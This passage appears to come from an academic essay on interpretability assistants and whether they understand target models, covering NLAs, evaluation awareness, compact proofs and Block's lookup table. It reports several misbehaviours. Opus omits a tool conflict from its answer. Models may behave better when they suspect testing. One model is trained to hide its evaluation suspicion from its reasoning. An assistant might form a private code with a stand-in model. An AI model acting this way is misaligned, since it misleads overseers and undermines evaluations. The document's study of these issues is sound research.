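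In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on it. A separate method, tracing how SAE features affect an output, also showed that the earlier answer had more influence than the tool's result. Deception came up in the NLA explanations only at the token where Opus gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. That conclusion is less secure, because the tracing confirmed where the answer came from but not whether Opus intended to mislead.

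### Does the model suspect a test?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better during the test than in ordinary use. Auditors call this recognition *evaluation awareness*, and they usually measure it by looking for suspicions in the model's written reasoning. This misses any suspicion the model doesn't express. Asking the model afterwards is also unreliable, because it may lie or notice clues it overlooked while answering.

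Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on 50 random tokens from each response by Opus 4.6. They counted a response as showing awareness of being tested if a grader found a reference to a test in at least one of the 50 explanations. By this measure, Opus showed awareness in 16% of responses on a test of destructive behaviour while coding, although it never mentioned any suspicion. It also showed awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark. Anthropic reports less than 1% for real conversations.

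These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation independently had a probability $p$ of a false alarm, the chance of wrongly counting a response would be

$$1 - (1-p)^{50}$$

which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.1%, and about 39% when $p$ is 1%. The researchers themselves say that the measure is useful for comparing conditions, not for estimating how strongly Opus believes it is in a test.

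Since nobody can observe that belief, they changed things that ought to affect it:

- They compared tests with real use. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 tests. It was 4% (2 of 50) on real coding sessions, and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations.
- They added or subtracted a direction in activation space associated with being tested. Measured awareness rose or fell as expected on all six tests they tried this on.
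- They rewrote test questions to seem more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a request from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Awareness was the same or lower on all eleven sets of questions, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The results are all in the expected direction, but they could have other explanations. The comparison with real use and the rewriting both change the text, so the NLA might be describing the format of a test question, whether or not the target notices that it is a test. Steering is better in this respect, but the NLA may only be reading out the direction that the researchers added. The NLA also clearly failed on a test of whether Opus would blackmail an engineer. Opus wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, and even explanations of the tokens next to those statements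 didn't mention a test.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to make it possible to check whether a model believes it is being evaluated when it doesn't say so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about models that add the symbol § to an answer when they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught it not to mention this in its reasoning. The model used the symbol in 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in 0.1% when told in its instructions that this was not an evaluation. On a set of harmful requests, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised its use of the symbol from 5% to 94% of answers.

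The researchers then tested whether several methods could predict the symbol from earlier activations. They built each method on the original model, so none had learned what the symbol meant. The table shows how often each method ranked an answer with the symbol above one without it. Each value is the median over four data sets, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Median score |
|---|---|
| Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into likely words | 0.717 |
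| Best linear probe | 0.661 |
| Activation oracle | 0.632 |
| The same model without oracle training | 0.580 |

No method was reliable on all four data sets, and these scores are somewhat optimistic because they are for the best version of each method. The oracle's training added little to what the original model could do, but the oracle received one activation at a time, and Bauer and colleagues have found that oracles often need more. Donnelly and colleagues didn't test NLAs.

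Their answer key may also omit some of the trained model's suspicions. The symbol mostly appeared with signs of an exam, such as a fixed answer format. On harmful requests, the original model sometimes said it suspected that someone was testing it, but the trained model rarely used the symbol unless told about an evaluation. If it had suspicions that it didn't mark, some of the methods' apparent mistakes could be correct detections.

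### Legal liability and dates

Auditors often have to judge a single claim without a benchmark. Huang and colleagues discuss two surprising claims about Llama that their Predictive Concept Decoder generated.

Llama refused 50 harmful requests, usually citing the user's safety. When the researchers asked the decoder whether Llama was more concerned about the user or itself, about half of the answers mentioned legal liability. Llama also often says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. When the researchers asked which non-numerical concepts Llama was considering, the decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of its answers. This would explain the error, since 9.11 comes after 9.9 if they are dates in September.

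| | Refusals and liability | Decimals and dates |
|---|---|---|
| How often the decoder makes the claim | about 50% | about 30% |
| How often a related concept is among the most active | 48 of 50 cases | over 90% |
| Effect of suppressing related parts of the target | not tested | corrects the error |

The decoder's answers and the concepts seem to support the claim about liability at least as well as the claim about dates, but the claim about dates also has experimental support (last row). In earlier work that Huang and colleagues cite, Meng and colleagues found that neurons related to dates contribute to Llama's errors on decimals, and that suppressing these neurons corrects the errors. This shows that the dates affect the answer. The refusal case has no such experiment, so legal concepts may be present without influencing the decision to refuse.

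Huang and colleagues describe the active legal concept as independent evidence because a separate procedure wrote its description. Only the description is independent, though, since the decoder reads the same list of concepts before it answers. If a legal concept is on the list, we should expect the decoder to talk about the law. Agreement between the concept and the answer helps to show where the answer came from, but it doesn't show that the answer is right.

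The concept is also very broad. Its description covers full stops, legal or formal contexts, responsibility and references to future events. Requests for help with a crime are likely to activate a concept like this whatever the reason for refusing. How much the 48 cases should change our minds depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{concept active} \mid \text{liability affects the refusal})}{P(\text{concept active} \mid \text{liability has no effect})}$$

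Suppose the top probability is 0.96. If the concept would be active in 90% of refusals that had nothing to do with liability, the ratio is about 1.07, and the concept's presence is almost no evidence. If it would be active in only 10% of them, the ratio is 9.6, and its presence would be substantial evidence. Researchers could start by measuring how often the concept is active when Llama refuses harmful requests that carry no legal risk.

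The wording of the question may also have contributed. Asking whether a model is concerned about "itself" invites an answer about liability, because legal trouble is an easy guess for something a company's assistant would avoid. Asking for "non-numerical concepts" also narrows the options, but dates are a less obvious answer. An NLA avoids this problem because it describes an activation without being given a specific question, though its claims can be just as false.

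## Whether success amounts to understanding

Researchers can correct Llama's mistake about 9.11 and 9.9 by suppressing neurons related to dates, but they may still not know how dates get mixed up with the comparison. Whether they understand the mistake depends on how much understanding requires. Whether the third premise of the argument from competence is true depends on this too. According to that premise, an assistant understands a target if it has information about the target's internals and uses it to answer questions. Most of these questions require predictions, so the premise is true only if predicting a model well is a way of understanding it.

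### Predicting, explaining and changing

Anyone who has seen Llama get the decimals wrong can predict that it will do so again, without being able to explain or correct the mistake. Geologists can explain an earthquake by the stress that had built up along a fault, but they couldn't have predicted the day or prevented it. People can also learn by trial and error to change a system while knowing very little about how it works.

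Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied an old computer chip as if it were a brain. The chip ran the Atari video game console, and another team had mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough to simulate it starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall. Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn in the simulation. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 made all three games fail. The other 385 mattered to only one or two of the games. Anyone with this list can disable Donkey Kong and leave the other games running. But the transistors that only Donkey Kong needs do simple jobs, such as forming part of an adder, that the other games happen not to need, so it would be wrong to call them Donkey Kong transistors.

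The simulation is an extreme case of prediction without explanation. It correctly predicts the state of every transistor at every moment and the effect of removing any of them. Electrical engineering students instead learn that such chips repeatedly read an instruction from memory, decode it, and then change a register or do some arithmetic. Jonas and Kording applied several standard neuroscience methods to the simulated chip, and none recovered this account. One method found transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the ones the researchers examined have no direct role in setting it.

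### What philosophers ask of understanding

Some philosophers tie understanding closely to prediction. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) argues that understanding a phenomenon consists in being able to use a theory to predict how a system behaves. For him, the crucial condition is that scientists find the theory intelligible, even if it contains idealisations or fictions. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, he proposes a test of intelligibility: scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as many small moving particles can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, without calculating by how much.

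Intelligibility depends on people as well as on theories. In *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, de Regt says that a theory's intelligibility depends on whether scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, de Regt and Dieks (2003) add that intelligibility can change over time. Huygens found Newton's gravity, which acts across empty space, very hard to accept as an explanation, but later physicists learned to reason with it easily.

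On this view, an assistant's correct predictions aren't enough for understanding. The assistant turns activations into answers, and we don't know whether anything in between works like a theory. If something does, it is in the assistant's weights, where scientists can't use it.

The philosopher James Woodward offers a different test, which seems more favourable to the third premise. He thinks a good explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Patching results answer questions of this kind, such as what the target would have output if the vector at "Paris" had come from "Rome". But Woodward also wants the answers to follow from a general relationship that shows what the outcome depends on. Other philosophers write of "grasping" such a relationship, roughly meaning being able to use it to work out new cases. A student who has memorised the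 answers to last year's exam could pass an identical exam this year without grasping the subject.

### A table with every answer

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that is an extreme version of the memorising student. It stores every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. At each turn, it picks a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it exhibits belongs to the programmers who wrote its replies. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

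An interpretability assistant could work in the same way. Researchers run the target on every possible patching question and record the results in a table. The assistant looks up the row for the Paris question and answers "Italy". It gets a perfect score and can even answer Woodward's questions, one row at a time. But nothing connects the rows, so the assistant can't tell that pasting at "Paris" stops having an effect after a certain layer because the information has already moved to another token. The table seems to understand nothing, and it is a counterexample to the third premise if we read that premise as a claim about what understanding is.

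The obvious reply is that no such table could exist. Block discusses an estimate of $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of 20 words, and supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. A patching question needs two sentences, a layer and a token. For a target with 32 layers, and counting one token per word, the table would have

$$10^{15} \times 10^{15} \times 32 \times 20 \approx 6 \times 10^{32}$$

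rows. An 8-billion-parameter model usually takes up about 16 gigabytes, or roughly $10^{11}$ bits. Even with one bit per row, the table would be more than $10^{21}$ times too large. If an assistant of that size does well on a random sample of rows it has never seen, it must have found regularities that let it store the answers in much less space.

This reply didn't trouble Block, since he was attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, and a machine that is possible only in principle can refute such a claim. The reply matters more here, because people who train assistants want to know about networks they can build, and the table can't be one of them. Block also argues that opponents who add to their definition of intelligence that the system must avoid this explosion in size have conceded his point, because they now care about how the system produces its answers. A defender of the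 argument from competence who adds a condition about compression makes the same concession. The concession is fairly small, though, because anyone can compare the size of an assistant with the number of cases without understanding how the assistant works.

### How far the size argument goes

The argument is weak for narrow tests. Suppose all the questions are about capitals, with 200 countries, three token positions and four blocks of layers. There are 200 × 199 ways to choose the two countries, so a table of every combination has about 478,000 rows. Each answer is one of 200 countries and fits in a byte, so the answers take up less than half a megabyte. An assistant could memorize much of the table, and a test on held-out rows would reveal this only if those rows didn't follow from a simple rule.

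Finding a rule is also a form of compression, and the rule may have little to do with the mechanism. An assistant can save a lot of space by learning that early pastes usually change the answer and late ones usually don't. Block imagines a smaller version of his own machine that combines some stored conversations with the kind of tricks Joseph Weizenbaum used in a program that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program found the word "father" and returned a question about what else came to mind about their father. A trained network could easily be a similar mixture of memorised cases, rules of thumb and perhaps some real knowledge of the mechanism.

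Simulation is a harder problem because it works on every case. The most convenient compression of all those patching results is the target itself, which can generate any of them and takes up only 16 gigabytes. Block argues similarly against his opponents, using the example of a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body. Its workload needn't grow out of control, since it keeps solving the same equations, but Block thinks it isn't doing philosophy when the person it imitates is. One can disagree with him about that and still accept the similar point about assistants, that a copy of the target can run the mechanism without being able to describe it.

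The size argument shows that an assistant which succeeds on enough varied and unseen cases is more than a table, but not whether it has learned tricks, simulates the target or knows the mechanism. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, argues that his machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not in its internal processes. Even people who side with Block could apply this idea by looking for questions that an assistant would answer differently depending on which of the three it is doing.

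### Unfamiliar interventions

One way to test for understanding is to use kinds of intervention that the assistant never saw in training. Suppose an assistant has seen thousands of pastes at words like "Paris". The researchers now paste in the Rome vector at an early layer and block all later tokens from attending to "Paris" from that layer on. The pasted vector has no route to the end of the sentence, so it can't affect the answer. Memorized results of ordinary pastes don't cover this case, and an assistant that relies on the rule that early pastes change the answer will say "Italy". An assistant that knows how information travels between tokens can work out that the paste makes no difference.

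Success on a wide range of such tests would be good evidence that an assistant's knowledge goes beyond the training task. Current training seems to produce something narrower. Hase and Potts, for instance, found that training on cues that favor an answer barely helped with cues that count against one. But a good enough simulation would pass all these tests too, just as the simulated chip gives the right result for any combination of missing transistors. To find out whether an assistant has an explanation, researchers have to ask for it and measure how useful it is.

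### Short proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure an explanation by how much work it saves in proving that a model performs well. They trained 151 tiny transformers, each with a single attention head, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The aim is to prove a lower bound $b$ on a model's accuracy over all $64^4$ inputs, which is about 16.8 million:

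$$\frac{1}{64^4} \sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\big[M(t) = \max(t)\big] \;\ge\; b$$

One can always prove this by running the model on every input. The proof gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%, but it is very long and, like the lookup table, requires no understanding of how the model works.

The researchers then worked out the mechanism. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next number down, and copies what it attends to. If the input is 12, 50, 3 and 49, then 50 gets about 77% of the attention and 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the model outputs 50. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof can use such facts to skip cases. For example, the second proof in the table below checks only inputs with at most three different numbers, and assumes the worst-case order.

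| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Avoid going through every set of three numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts hardly vary | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

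The last column counts the numbers one would still have to measure to describe the model's behaviour fully, given the proof's assumptions. The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower.

This is a promising measure of understanding because it penalises both long lists of cases and false explanations. A list of cases gives a long proof. If an explanation is vague or wrong, the proof has to assume the worst possible value for everything the explanation leaves out, which weakens the guarantee. Some of the shorter proofs treat the attention pattern as depending only on the size of the numbers. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be better for models where this was closer to true.

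*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of the method, in which a program takes a model's weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound on the model's performance. In principle, such a program could check an assistant's explanations during training. Its score would reward an explanation for being short as well as accurate, and so would already include the condition that Block's opponents had to add.

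In practice the method doesn't yet work on language models, mainly because worst-case errors pile up. Suppose each layer can at most double any error it receives, and the explanation adds an error of 0.01 of its own at each layer:

$$\varepsilon_\ell = 2\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + 0.01$$

After 32 layers the bound on the error is about 43 million, even if the real errors mostly cancel out. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) shows how to derive proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) that describes many layers with one set of features, so that nobody would need to write each proof by hand. For a story-writing model with 33 million parameters, the bounds are informative for single MLP layers but not for the whole model. The paper also reduces one source of error with a training penalty, which raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from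 30% to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

The behavior to be verified is also harder to define in larger models. A program can check whether a model has found the largest of four numbers, but proving that a model refuses harmful requests would first require a formal definition of a harmful request.

### Recovering a known design

Jonas and Kording suggest another measure, trying a method on a system whose design people already know, such as a microprocessor. They consider several definitions of success without settling on one. Understanding the chip might mean being able to repair a broken one, or to describe a part so exactly that an artificial replacement would work. They also borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, in which understanding a system means knowing what problem it solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure.

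These demands go far beyond predicting removals. The results of removing each transistor in three games amount to 10,530 yes-or-no answers, which fit in little more than a kilobyte. An assistant could know all of them and still be unable to find the adder. For language models, the nearest equivalent is a transformer compiled from a known program. An assistant would have to recover the program, and researchers could then test its version against the transformer on new inputs and under new interventions. The agents that Khan and colleagues tested on compiled circuits often identified the overall task but did worse at describing individual components.

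A known design is a fair test only if the unknown systems resemble it. Engineers divide chips into neat modules because people have to design and repair them, but nothing forces training to produce a network that people would find neat. The failures on the chip also have a more ordinary explanation, which is that Jonas and Kording simulated only the start-up of three games. They think they would have learned more from removing parts of the chip if they could have made it repeat a single operation.

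The third premise seems too generous. A copy of the target that answers by simulating itself has and uses information about the target's internals, but might be unable to explain how the target works. It would be more reasonable to say that an assistant understands part of a target if it can predict the effects of unfamiliar interventions on that part and give an explanation from which someone else could derive the same predictions. So far, general-purpose models with experimental tools have come closer to doing both than assistants trained on checkable questions.

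### Whose understanding

Even an assistant that met this standard might leave people as puzzled as before. The fourth premise is that it can pass its understanding on to them.

People understand many things that contain too much detail for one person to hold in mind, which is how the commenter on Gao's essay described models. Hardly anyone could recall the role of all 3,510 transistors in the Atari's chip, but some people know how the registers and the adder work together, others know how to build an adder from logic gates, and they can explain their part to one another. De Regt analyses understanding mainly at the level of scientific communities, which fits this case well. An assistant could be a useful member of such a community if it can explain its part, but it is more like a measuring instrument if it can only give answers.

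The chip has levels, each of which can be described with a few parts. Language models may not have such simple descriptions. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation, which people could follow, of why small errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, the assistant may know things about the target that it can't explain briefly, even if it is honest and writes well. People might still learn new concepts that make some of this easier to express, as physicists did with gravity.

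### Steinhardt's ways of getting knowledge out

Huang and colleagues have built only the bottleneck, one of several parts of Steinhardt's answer to this problem. It lets people see what information the decoder had, but concepts like the names "Luis" and "Jeff" were probably more useful to the decoder than they would be to most readers. The concepts' interpretability scores came from a simulator model, so they don't measure what a person can learn from a list of concepts.

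Steinhardt also suggests asking assistants for claims that people can test. This is probably the safest part of his proposal, since a person who runs the test doesn't have to trust the assistant. One such claim was the suspicion that someone had translated only half of Claude's training examples, which turned out to be right. Still, a person who has confirmed fifty separate claims may have no idea how they fit together, which would leave them in much the same position as the table. The assistant also decides which claims to offer, so a person can test every one of them without hearing about what matters most.

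The most ambitious part is the reward for how well people perform after reading the assistant's answers. Whether this reward measures understanding depends on the task people are given. If they have to predict the target's next answer, the assistant can earn the full reward by telling them that answer, and they can predict it perfectly without learning how the target works. A better reward would count only how well they do on new questions once they no longer have the assistant's help.

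A language model used as a stand-in for the person can consider far more information at once and may pick up hints that people would miss. If it trains together with the assistant, the two could also develop a private code, as Dingeto's small models did. The reward would then rise while the explanations became less useful to people.

### Measuring what people learn

Steinhardt's essay reports no test with people. In the largest experiments on these tools, language models took the place of the human user. Hase and Potts used a model as the reader whose predictions they rewarded, and AI agents did the investigating in *AuditBench* and in Anthropic's search for a planted motive. When people took part, they usually judged explanations or wrote descriptions for comparison. Khan and colleagues, for example, had people judge the descriptions of ten components of Llama. Such judgments show whether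 an explanation looks right to someone who already knows the answer, but not whether it would teach someone who doesn't. The fourth premise is therefore still a plan that has yet to be confirmed.

Researchers could test directly whether the assistant teaches people about the target model by giving one group an hour with the assistant and another an hour with ordinary transcripts of the target's behaviour. Both groups would then predict, without help, what the target will do on new inputs and after new interventions. If the first group got 90% right while the assistant was available but 62% afterwards, and the transcript group got 60%, the assistant would have provided excellent answers while teaching people almost nothing. A third group could read explanations of a different model, to check whether any improvement comes from information about this target or just from thinking about language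 models for an hour.

Experiments that measure how much explanations help people are too slow and expensive to supply a training reward, but researchers could use them to check whether a language model can stand in for people. If the explanations that help the model most also help people most, researchers would have a reason to train on the model's performance. They would need to repeat the comparison during training, because the assistant is rewarded for explanations that help the model, and these could stop being the ones that help people.
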